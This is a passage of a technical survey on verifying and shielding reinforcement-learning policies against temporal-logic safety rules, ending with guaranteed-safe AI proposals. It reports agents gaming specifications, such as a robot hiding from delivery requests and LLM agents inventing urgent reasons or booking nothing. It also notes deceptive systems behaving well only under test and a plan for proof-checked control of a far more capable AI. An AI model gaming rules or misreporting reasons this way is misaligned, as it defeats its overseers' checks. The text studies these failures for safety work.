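The agent in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) learns the whole model from data. It trains one neural network to predict what will happen next in a compressed, or "latent", description of the world, and another to label the predicted states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples several imagined futures. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a threshold, the shield checks other actions. If none of them looks safe, the agent acts at random.

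Latent shielding needs no hand-written model and can handle high-dimensional observations, but it has no formal guarantee, as He and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that the shield checks only a sample of possible futures. If an action has a 1% risk, 20 sampled futures will all miss it with probability 0.82. Another reason is that the shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead. A one-step look-ahead would let the corridor robot into cell 2, because the hazard is two slides away.

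Using a learned model also brings back the original problem of violations during training. Early on, the safety network may label every state as unsafe, which would stop the agent from collecting the data it needs to correct the mistake. He and colleagues therefore leave the shield off until the network's errors level out. Until then, nothing prevents violations, and the network needs examples of them to learn which states are unsafe. They report that the method reduced unsafe behaviour during training and performed about as well in tests as earlier shields with exact models. The method is useful in a simulator, but it doesn't protect a physical robot before the shield is turned on.

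A related method, approximate model-based shielding, does have probabilistic guarantees, and *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall, 2024) extends them to continuous environments. These guarantees still depend on the accuracy of the approximate model.

### Shields for continuous motion

In the corridor, the removal procedure also determines whether a shield can exist, because none can if it removes the robot's starting cell. But the procedure can't check infinitely many positions, speeds and steering angles one by one. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they call a shield "proper" if it can offer a safe action in every state. This requires the rules to be realisable, meaning that whatever the environment does, some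 action keeps all of them.

Realisability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that the rules can all be met at once in some circumstances. Suppose a robot must never touch a wall and must never return to a region within ten steps of leaving it. It can follow both rules in a large ring-shaped corridor but not in a dead end. If the building may contain dead ends, the rules are satisfiable but not realisable, and at some point there would be no action that the shield could allow.

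Kim and colleagues write their rules in an extension of LTL with real-valued variables. A realisability check in this language may never finish, because a formula can refer back to earlier values without limit. They prove that the check always finishes if the current state and action fully determine the next values of the variables in the rule. The designer can then write the formula in terms of where the next step will lead instead of referring to the past. Their method assumes that the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics and that they aren't random. While the robot is running, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

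A small example in the paper shows that a shield enforces only the formula it is given. An agent at position x on a line takes a step a and must never go below 0. The printed rule forbids steps below −1 when x is below 1. But from x = 0.5, this rule allows a step of −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. Requiring x + a ≥ 0 would be correct, and it is realisable because the agent can always stand still.

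In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, a robot used a laser scanner to navigate around unknown obstacles. Without a shield, it reached its target in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%. At that rate, the robot would have about a 70% chance of colliding at least once in 100 episodes. They report that the shield made the robot safe without lowering its success rate.

Control engineers often use a control barrier function for the same purpose. This is a function of the state that is positive in the safe region and negative outside it. In the simplest case, it is the robot's margin m, the distance from the hazard zone minus the required clearance. At each step, a filter requires

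m_next ≥ (1 − η)m

for some η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, the robot can use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. If the agent wants to drive 1 metre towards the zone from a margin of 2 metres, the filter shortens the move to 0.4 metres. After t steps, the margin is at least 0.8ᵗ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019).

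The inequality protects the robot only if there is always an action that satisfies it, which is the realisability problem again. A heavy robot moving at 2 metres per second can't always make its next move as short as it needs to. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop, so a valid barrier function has to include speed as well as distance.

Fulton and Platzer's "verifiably safe" learning starts with a mathematical proof about such dynamics. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, this line of work uses differential dynamic logic, a language for specifying and proving properties of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. For the heavy robot, a proof might show that it can safely continue at speed v for another 0.1 seconds if it is at least 0.1v + v²/(2b) from the zone, where b is the braking power. One proof covers every speed and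 distance, and the agent may choose any action that meets the condition.

Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with uncertainty about the model. Their method generates a set of feasible models from an initial model and recorded runs, and the agent must then safely find out which is most accurate. Suppose the robot's brakes might slow it by either 2 or 1 metres per second squared. At a speed of 2 metres per second, the condition requires 1.2 metres of distance with the stronger brakes and 2.2 metres with the weaker ones. A robot that keeps to 2.2 metres is safe in both cases, and one braking test from that distance shows which model is right. If the brakes are weaker than either model assumes, the proof doesn't apply.

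### Several robots

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow crossing, and each can go or wait. The only unsafe combination is for both to go. A central shield that controls both robots can let one through. But if each robot has its own shield and can't rely on the other, both shields have to forbid "go", and neither robot ever crosses.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract assigns each robot a safety formula to obey, such as "always wait at this crossing", and the other robots' shields may rely on it. Before training, software checks that the formulas together imply the shared safety rule, that every robot will always have at least one permitted action, and that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the formulas true. Because the software checks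 the whole contract at once, two robots can safely rely on each other to obey their formulas.

Several contracts may pass, and some allow better teamwork than others. A separate learning algorithm tries them out and favours those with the highest team reward, switching only between episodes. The largest test environments had up to 12,001 candidate contracts, and up to 390 passed.

In one of the six benchmarks, a simulated warehouse, an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Ordinary separate shields can't enforce this rule, because whether one robot's move clears the way depends on what the other does in the same step. Contracts made a decentralised shield possible there and in two other benchmarks with the same problem. Where ordinary separate shields did work, contracts raised the reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team.

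Adalat and colleagues prove that the robots can achieve the best safe team reward if one of the approved contracts permits it, but they don't prove that the learning algorithm will find that contract.

### Why a shield cannot make the robot charge

A shield blocks actions that would make a violation unavoidable, which suits safety rules. A robot waiting in cell 3 can always leave later to charge, so one more step of waiting never makes the charging rule, GF c, impossible to satisfy. The shield therefore allows every step, even if the robot waits there forever and violates the rule.

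Most designs therefore leave liveness to the reward, as the safe padding method does. This works only if the shield allows a way to reach the goal. If the packing station were in cell 2, the worst-case shield would permanently keep the robot away from it, whatever the reward.

A shield can, however, enforce the deadline version of the rule, which requires one charger visit in every 500 steps. It counts the steps and blocks waiting in cell 3 when only two steps remain. But this approach fails if the robot's wheels sometimes spin without moving it, as in the first warehouse example, where each move had a 5% chance of failing. The opponent in the worst-case game could make every move fail, so no deadline would be realisable, even though the chance of ten failures in a row is only about one in ten trillion.

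A probabilistic shield can handle the spinning wheels. With a threshold of 0.1% for missing the deadline, it would let the robot wait in cell 3 until four steps were left and then make it drive, with about a 0.05% chance of missing the deadline. A robot that always waited that long would have about an even chance of missing at least one of its first 1,400 deadlines.

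## How is a trained policy verified against its formula?

Suppose the warehouse robot finishes training with an average robustness of 0.85, on a scale where no run can score above 1. Runs that break the rule score 0 or less, so the average can't exceed the proportion of runs that keep the rule. At least 85% of runs therefore keep it.

The average alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because a policy that scores 1 in 85% of runs and barely below 0 in the rest has almost the same average. The average can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that scores 1 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the other 10% averages 0.85, while one that scores 0.1 in every run averages only 0.1 but never breaks the rule. An agent trained to maximise average robustness would learn the first policy.

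The average proves even less if scores can be large. Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, recorded 100 runs of an agent driving in the game Mario Kart with a speed limit of 900. The robustness score for the speed rule is the limit minus the run's top speed, so it can be as high as 900. After retraining, the scores totaled 1,008, or about 10 per run, although 17 runs broke the limit. An average of 10 proves only that at least about 1% of the runs complied.

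A second rule required the kart to return to the track soon after leaving it. Of 100 runs, 99 complied, and the scores totaled 80, which fits 99 scores of 1 and one of −19. The average of 0.80 proves that at least 80% of runs complied. If a developer also knows that every violation scores −19 or lower, the same average proves at least 99% compliance, which matches the actual rate.

A high training score therefore doesn't verify a policy. The methods below take a trained policy with fixed weights and calculate or bound the probability that it satisfies the exact formula.

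### Model checking

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Software computes the probability of moving from s to s′ by multiplying the policy's probability of choosing each action in s by the probability that the action leads to s′, then summing over all actions.

Suppose the robot's world has only three states: aisle, charger and hazard zone. In the aisle, the network chooses a short cut with probability 0.2 and a detour with probability 0.8. The short cut ends at the charger with probability 0.9 and in the hazard zone with probability 0.1. The detour ends at the charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in the aisle. The chain then has these probabilities from the aisle:

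- To the charger: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- To the hazard zone: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Back to the aisle: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

If x is the probability of reaching the charger without entering the zone, then

x = 0.58 + 0.40x

and x is about 0.967. If the robot stays on the charger once it arrives, this is also the probability that it satisfies G ¬h ∧ GF c. If it goes back to work after each charge, it takes the same 3.3% risk on every trip, and the probability of keeping the rule for ever is 0.

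For a general LTL formula, the software first combines the chain with the formula's automaton. A finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it can't leave, then visits every state in that group infinitely often. With Büchi acceptance, the probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of entering a group that contains an accepting state, which the software finds by solving linear equations like the one above.

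PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs for such calculations. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connected Storm to a standard library of training environments, so that software can build the chain by querying a trained network. When a policy chose between actions at random, the tool treated the policy as always taking the most likely one. It would therefore treat our robot as always taking the detour and report a 100% chance of reaching the charger safely.

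In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) include every action the policy might take. Their software starts from the initial state, gets the action probabilities from the network, adds every state that could come next, and repeats this until no new states appear. They compared the two approaches on policies trained for three small games.

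| Game and event | Probability, most likely actions only | Probability, all actions | States (all actions) | Time (all actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

The shortcut made no difference in two games. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall while objects fall, it made a policy that was certain to have a collision look perfectly safe. The collision was certain because an action with a small probability at each step is almost sure to occur eventually.

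Building the chain took nearly all of the time in the last column, and checking it took almost none. The network can be any size because the software only queries it. The bottleneck is the number of states. A warehouse with 10,000 floor positions, 100 battery levels and one other moving robot has 10 billion states, and building the chain would take about ten years at the speed of the Crazy Climber test. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that Storm can also work "on the fly", exploring only the most relevant parts of a chain. This helps if the formula depends on a small part of the world.

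Gross and Spieker's method requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. A policy can meet the last condition by taking the automaton's state as input, because it then needs no other memory in the product MDP. In that case, the software has to build the Markov chain from the product, which has more states than the environment alone.

### Interval MDPs

A robot that moves through continuous space has infinitely many states, so software can't list them. The software can group states into regions, but the policy usually behaves differently at different points in a region. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each action a range of probabilities in each region. If the policy turns left with probability 0.1 at one end of a region and 0.3 at the other, the region's range for "left" must cover at least 0.1 to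 0.3.

The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The software solves it for the worst case, as if an opponent chose the robot's exact position in each region and the transition probabilities within their limits. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting probability of failure is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within a given number of steps.

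Suppose a robot needs ten steps to drive past the hazard zone, and at each step the network steers it into the zone with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02, depending on the robot's position. If one region covers the whole passage, the software has to use 0.02 for every step, and the bound on the probability of entering the zone is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the probability never exceeds 0.002 in the first five steps, splitting the passage into two regions of five steps each lowers the bound to about 10.5% for the same policy.

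Much of the method is therefore deciding where to split regions. Bacci and Parker's software samples points in a region, estimates how much the network's choices vary there, and splits the region where this reduces the variation most. To find the ranges, it encodes the network as an optimisation problem, so the computation required grows with the network, unlike the computation required to query one. An earlier method, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used ordinary MDPs as its abstractions. Ordinary MDPs are enough when the network always picks the same action in a given state, but verifying a policy that randomises requires the ranges.

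Bacci and Parker assume that each action has one known effect and that only the policy is random, though they say other discrete randomness would be easy to add. Their bound covers a fixed number of steps, so it can verify "never h in the next 20 steps" but not G ¬h.

### Supermartingales

A single certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps and infinitely many states. The usual certificate for random systems is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

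Suppose V assigns a number to every state and is never negative. It equals v where the robot starts and is at least L everywhere in the hazard zone, and outside the zone it is a supermartingale. Let q be the probability that the robot ever enters the zone, and freeze V at the moment of entry. Its expected value can't rise above v, but it must eventually be at least qL, because runs that enter the zone end with a value of at least L. So qL ≤ v, and

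q ≤ v / L

For example, if V starts at 1 and is at least 20 in the zone, the robot has at most a 5% chance of ever entering it.

To see how little work a check can take, imagine an aisle of numbered cells that has no far end, with the hazard zone at cell 0. At each step the robot moves one cell away from the zone with probability 0.9 and one cell towards it with probability 0.1. Let V be (1/9)ⁿ in cell n. The expected next value is

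0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/9)ⁿ × (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)ⁿ

This line covers every cell in the endless aisle. V is 1 in the zone, so a robot that starts in cell 3 has at most a 1 in 729 chance of ever entering the zone. Using (1/2)ⁿ instead also passes the check, but the resulting bound of 1 in 8, though correct, is less useful.

For a neural policy in continuous space, nobody can guess V by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, wanted a robot to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p. Their V has to meet four conditions:

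- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at the next step.

For p = 0.95, the threshold in the unsafe region is 20, as in the example above. The fourth condition also guarantees that, with probability 1, the robot either reaches the target or gets to a state where V is at least 20, because V can't go below 0 and so can't keep falling for ever.

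A learner trains the policy and V together, and a verifier then checks the conditions. If the verifier finds a state where one fails, the learner trains on that state and tries again. The verifier tests the fourth condition only on a grid of points, so it has to rule out a violation in the gaps. It does this with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. At every grid point, the expected fall in V must be more than τK, where τ is the grid spacing and

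K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1)

The three constants belong to V, the robot's dynamics and the policy. If they are 2, 1 and 3, K is 10, and a grid spacing of 0.01 requires V to fall by more than 0.1 per step, which is a lot for a function that starts at 1 or less. A spacing of 0.001 reduces the requirement to 0.01 but needs a thousand times as many points in three dimensions. The training loss therefore favours networks with small constants.

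Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a time limit of three hours. The highest probabilities they certified were 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for an agent avoiding two obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher.

They also tried to certify existing policies after only brief training. With the policy fixed, the search for V failed on all three tasks. When the learner could adjust the policy too, it certified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on obstacle avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum. When a search fails, the policy may be unsafe, or the learner may have missed a certificate that exists.

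*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same difficulty in continuous time, where developers often retrain a controller and retry certification with little guidance on what to improve. It too trains the controller and certificate jointly. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) instead takes a given controller and trains only the certificate. This certificate can also show that the system stays in the target region after reaching it.

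### Value functions as certificates

GF c requires the robot to reach the charger infinitely often, not just once. To prove this, we need a function W that is never negative and falls on average by at least ε at every step the robot spends away from the charger. At the charger, W may jump to any value. If W is 12 when the robot leaves and ε is 0.1, the robot takes at most 120 steps on average to return. The same argument applies after every visit, so the robot keeps coming back with probability 1.

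Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that ordinary reinforcement learning already computes such a function. Give the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, with discount factor γ, and let V(s) be the policy's expected return from state s. Then

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate if the robot always gets back to the charger and there is an upper limit on how long this takes on average. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot drives straight to the charger and stays there:

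| Steps from the charger | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value V | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Certificate W | 2.71 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

Each step brings the same future reward closer, so V rises and W falls.

The theorem covers all of LTL, in finite and continuous worlds. It uses Streett automata, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (A, B). For each pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. Each pair needs its own reward and certificate. The automaton for G ¬h ∧ GF c has one pair, where A contains every automaton state and B contains only "charged".

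For more complicated pairs, the simple reward requires knowing which groups of states the policy can never leave, which is usually unrealistic. A second design rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and discounts only at those steps. The theorem sets a minimum ratio of reward to penalty that depends on how long the policy takes to reach B, although Abate and colleagues say that this design requires only the specification. With γ = 0.99, the ratio must be at least 8.4 if the policy needs up to 7 steps on average, and about 15,000 if it needs up to 500.

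Software checks the conditions on W directly, and if they hold, the certificate is valid regardless of where W came from. A badly chosen reward or an inaccurate value can therefore make the check fail, but it can't produce a false proof.

Abate and colleagues ran their tests on eight formulas in a slippery maze of 20 × 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. One formula had the form of the warehouse rule, "keep visiting a, keep visiting b, and never enter h". For each formula, they checked one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The certificates for the satisfying policies all passed, those for the other policies all failed, and PRISM confirmed all 16 verdicts.

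PRISM could do so because the maze is small, and a world that small doesn't need the certificates. They would be useful in continuous worlds, which Abate and colleagues leave for future work. They also calculated the values exactly from known probabilities rather than learning them from experience. Learned values contain errors, and the check may tolerate only very small ones. For example, if a robot charges every 500 steps and γ is 0.99, W falls by only about 0.00007 at the first step after the robot leaves the charger.

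To establish safety, the certificate needs an invariant as well as W. An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting point and that the policy never leaves. For the warehouse rule, it can't include "failed", because W would have to keep falling there forever. The invariant therefore has to prove G ¬h by itself, and Abate and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. Their certificates also apply only to rules that hold with probability 1, which excludes a robot with even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the zone.

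### Testing with a confidence level

Developers often have no usable model of the robot's world, but they can run the policy many times and count violations. If the violation rate is 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent runs is at most about 5%. So, for any policy and any world, 3,000 independent runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

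This figure holds only for runs like those in the test. If all 3,000 took place on a dry floor, it doesn't apply to an oily one. If each run lasted 500 steps, the figure doesn't cover step 501, and no number of finite runs can confirm GF c. A rate of 0.1% per run may also be too high, since a robot that makes 20 runs a day would break the rule about once every 50 days.

Small tests provide much weaker evidence. In the Mario Kart study, all 100 runs met the time limit after retraining, but the true failure rate could still be almost 3%. Every run took place on the same track without opponents. A developer who finds a violation and retrains the policy needs new test cases, since the new policy may have learned to handle only the old ones.

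Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine testing with learning. They start from a hand-built controller that is already safe and proceed in three steps:

- They add random disturbances to the controller's commands and test whether it still satisfies the formula. If it does, they enlarge the range of disturbances and test again, until a test fails. They keep the largest range that passed.
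- They train an agent that may adjust the controller's commands, but only within that range. Its reward covers performance alone.
- They test the finished agent in the same way as the controller.

Each test runs the policy N times and records the lowest score. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run has at least a 1 − ε chance of scoring no lower than that. The tests used 50 runs and ε = 0.05, so a positive lowest score means the policy satisfies the formula in at least 95% of runs, with 92.3% confidence.

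The third step is necessary because random disturbances tend to cancel out, while an agent can choose them all in the same direction. Suppose a disturbance can shift the robot sideways by up to 1 centimetre per step. After 500 steps, random shifts would typically leave the robot about 13 centimetres off course, while an agent that always shifted it left by the full centimetre would leave it 5 metres off. In the experiment, the agent learned to choose mostly commands near the edge of its range.

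The robot had to drive to a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. Whenever the obstacle was ahead and their projected paths came within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot had to turn in a prescribed direction, much as ships must. The disturbed controller's lowest score was 0.276 and the trained agent's was 0.221, so both passed. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, also ran on a real robot.

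A run scores −1 if it breaks the rule, and otherwise its score depends on how close the robot got to the goal and how quickly, so the scores don't measure a safety margin. The agent averaged 0.78 over 200 runs, against 0.76 for the undisturbed controller, a difference well within the noise. The gain may have been so small because the agent could change the robot's speed by at most 2 millimetres per second. The method suits cases where a safe controller exists and needs only modest improvement, though a 95% guarantee still allows one violation in every 20 runs.

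### Choosing a method

| Method | Network size | World | Required knowledge | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Any | Finite, about 41,000 states in Gross and Spieker's largest test | All transition probabilities | The exact probability, over unlimited time |
| Interval MDPs | Small | Continuous, few dimensions | The effect of every action | An upper limit on failure within a fixed number of steps |
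| Supermartingales | Small (two layers of 128 units in Žikelić and colleagues' tests) | Continuous, few dimensions | The dynamics, their Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the noise | A lower limit on success, over unlimited time |
| Testing | Any | Any | Independent runs under realistic conditions | A limit on the violation rate, at a stated confidence, for runs of the tested length |

The first three methods treat their model of the world as correct, and all four rely on the labels. If the robot has a shield, a developer should verify the policy and shield together, because the shield changes which states the robot reaches.

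The main obstacle to grid-based certificates is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. At 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional world needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. The four-legged robot in the soft-label experiments, which has a 37-dimensional state, would need 10⁷⁴. Large networks are also difficult to verify. Gross and Spieker say that methods for analysing the inside of a network, such as Bacci and Parker's, scale poorly to many layers and neurons. Sanano and colleagues say that certificates work reasonably well only for small and medium-sized networks.

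For a large network in a complicated world, testing is the remaining option. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a violation. If each run lasted ten minutes, a single robot would need 57 years, so most of the runs would have to be in a simulator, and the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

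## Who writes the formula and the model, and could this cover general-purpose AI agents?

People supply the formula, the labels and the model of the world, so a correct proof can still rest on a mistake in any of them.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose the warehouse robot receives delivery requests by radio. Let r mean "a request arrives" and d mean "the robot completes a delivery". The rule "whenever a request arrives, deliver the parcel" becomes

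G(r → F d)

The formula requires a delivery only after a request. If the robot parks behind a steel rack where it has no radio signal, no request ever arrives and the formula is true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Another example is the boat that obeyed its racing rules by never touching a tile.

Training can push an agent towards such behaviour. The automaton for this formula has an accepting state, "nothing pending", and a non-accepting state, "pending". Under the two-discount reward, a robot that never leaves "nothing pending" earns a return of exactly 1. A robot that serves every request earns slightly less, because each step with a request pending discounts its later rewards by a factor of γ. The best policy is therefore to avoid receiving requests, and a model checker would confirm that this policy satisfies the rule with probability 1.

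A developer can also use the model checker to compute the probability of F r. If it is 0, the policy satisfies the rule vacuously. But this test misses a robot that accepts one easy request and then hides. It is safer to define r using something the robot can't influence, such as the order server's record of what customers have sent. Hiding then leaves requests pending forever, which breaks the rule. Even so, a single delivery could satisfy the rule for ten earlier requests, since d doesn't specify which parcel the robot delivered.

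The same problem affects language-model agents, which call software tools such as a booking service. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises a business-travel manual that requires an agent to check the distance before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops obeys both rules, so Anand and colleagues add a rule that a booking must eventually succeed. They report that agents without their system often book nothing.

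### Labels that miss the hazard

Suppose a chemical spill covers a row of ten tiles across an aisle, but the floor map marks only nine of them as h. A robot that crossed at random would hit the unmarked tile one time in ten. A trained robot will probably cross there on every trip, because that is the fastest route that keeps G ¬h true on the map.

None of the methods described so far would detect the labeling error. The proof of G ¬h is correct for the labels it uses, the shield lets the robot through, and a test that counts violations using the same map finds none. Somebody has to compare the labels with independent evidence, for instance by checking the robot's wheels for chemicals.

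Anand and colleagues found a gap of this kind in an existing benchmark for office procedures. Its evaluator doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so it accepts some runs that break the rules and can treat booking the wrong flight the same as booking the right one.

A label is even less reliable if the agent can influence it. The travel manual allows business class only for an urgent reason, and Anand and colleagues saw agents invent one. A labelling function that relied on the agent's stated reason would record "urgent" and approve the booking. Their system instead takes the reason from the traveller's original request.

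### From English to formulas

Most people who know what a robot should do can't write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and robotics. The model first rewrites a requirement in stilted English with words such as "always" and "until", and ordinary software converts that into LTL. A checker then rejects any formula that nothing could satisfy or that everything satisfies.

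The result was logically equivalent to the reference formula for 27.8% of test requirements. Quansah and Bonnah also report that 86% of outputs were well formed and passed the checks, but these checks say nothing about meaning. According to their analysis of the errors, out of every 100 requirements:

- about 28 produce the right formula
- about 20 produce a wrong formula that the checks catch
- about 52 produce a wrong formula that passes.

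So only about one in three of the formulas that pass is right.

In a sample of 100 undetected errors, 41 put an operator in the wrong place and 28 confused similar operators, such as "until" (U) and "weak until" (W). The rule ¬h U c requires the robot to reach the charger eventually, but ¬h W c also allows it to avoid the hazard zone forever without reaching the charger.

Training the model with rewards for formulas that pass the checks raised the equivalence rate from 18.2% to 27.8%. Automatic repair was less useful, since formulas that needed it were right only 18.4% of the time.

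General-purpose language models did worse in this test, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15.4%. But the models tested date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about those available in 2026. Equivalence is also a strict standard, because an English sentence can have several reasonable readings and only one matches the reference.

Another approach is to test a formula on examples. In Anand and colleagues' system, one language model translates the manual into a formula while another writes sample runs and marks each as allowed or forbidden. Software reports where the formula and the marks disagree, and the models revise both until the two agree or the attempts run out. This required a strong model. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the formula is right. Both models could misread the manual in the same way.

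People can also choose between formulas by judging examples. A warehouse manager deciding between ¬h U c and ¬h W c only has to say whether a robot that never charges is acceptable.

### What LTL leaves out

Some requirements cannot be written as an LTL formula, however good the translator. Suppose the robot must serve two customers equally fast. A policy that takes 5 minutes for both is fair, and so is one that takes 10 minutes for both. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, so a formula that accepted both policies would have to accept each of their runs. It would then also accept a policy that takes 5 minutes for one customer and 10 for the other. Checking this kind of fairness requires comparing runs, as does checking many privacy rules.

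LTL also describes only what happens on a run, not what could have happened, so it cannot express the requirement "The robot must always be able to get back to the charger." A robot that chooses to stay in an aisle produces the same trace whether or not the door behind it is locked.

Basic facts in LTL are true or false, with no names or amounts attached. In the travel example, a short distance between two cities should rule out flights on that route only, so Anand and colleagues have to track every route separately. They use a constraint solver to check details such as the class of the ticket.

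*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that standard temporal logics treat a system as either satisfying a property or not, whereas the safety of language-model agents is a matter of probability. Probabilistic LTL handles this by bounding the probability that a formula holds, as in "G ¬h holds with probability at least 0.999".

Legal and social norms cause a different difficulty, because they often say what to do after a breach. Take "never enter the zone, but if you do, leave at once":

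G ¬h ∧ G(h → X ¬h)

The second half has no effect, since a robot that never enters the zone satisfies it automatically. Once the robot enters, the whole formula is false, whether it leaves at once or stays all day. A ranking of rules or a penalty for each step in the zone would distinguish these two cases.

Exceptions are also awkward, because the designer has to rewrite the original rule for each new one. If the robot should be allowed to enter the zone to reach an injured person, adding a clause to G ¬h with "and" won't allow it, because this can only add restrictions.

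### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, a group of 17 researchers proposed applying the same three-part scheme of model, formula and proof to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of danger.
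- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides collectively how much risk to allow.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

They argue for this approach by pointing to the weaknesses of testing. Testers may miss a failure, conditions may change after release, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That distance supports the conclusion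 only weakly, since 95% confidence would take about three times as many miles, as with the robot's test runs.

These are good reasons to want more than tests, but a proof depends on the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a designer would need formal definitions of harm and causation to specify a rule such as "never harm a human". They concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, though proposals exist.

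### A proof as the price of release

David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author, has his own plan for using such proofs with AI systems more capable than people. It works roughly as follows:

- People write a specification in probabilistic LTL, with help from AI assistants that aren't smarter than humans. They also need a model of the relevant part of the world.
- A far more capable AI, kept isolated, looks for a policy in the form of a much smaller neural network. It also has to produce an argument that this policy meets the specification in the model.
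- If the argument passes a formal check, people can release the policy. Otherwise the policy stays where it is.

The plan relies on proofs that can be much easier to check than to find. For example, one line of algebra was enough to check the supermartingale for the whole endless aisle. Because people can check the proof, they don't have to trust the AI that found it.

Critics doubt that anyone could carry out the check. Listing the states of a single warehouse could take years, and a model of even one city would be far larger. Grouping states makes the model smaller but less precise.

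Dalrymple replies that software can compute valid bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states, for example with interval MDPs. If the bounds are too loose to justify a policy, nobody releases the policy, so the failure is disappointing but not disastrous. He agrees that existing methods won't scale well, and he expects AI to help find the proofs. He thinks the hard problem is building world models out of smaller, compatible parts.

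His reply explains why the method would be safe, but it doesn't show that the method would ever approve a useful policy, since a checker that rejected everything would be just as safe. If no useful policy were approved, developers would be under pressure to release systems without proofs, and the plan depends on their agreeing not to.

Other critics ask how a formula could rule out manipulation. A policy might satisfy every rule about physical harm while persuading people of things that are false or bad for them. A specification that forbids this would seem to need a definition of legitimate persuasion, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

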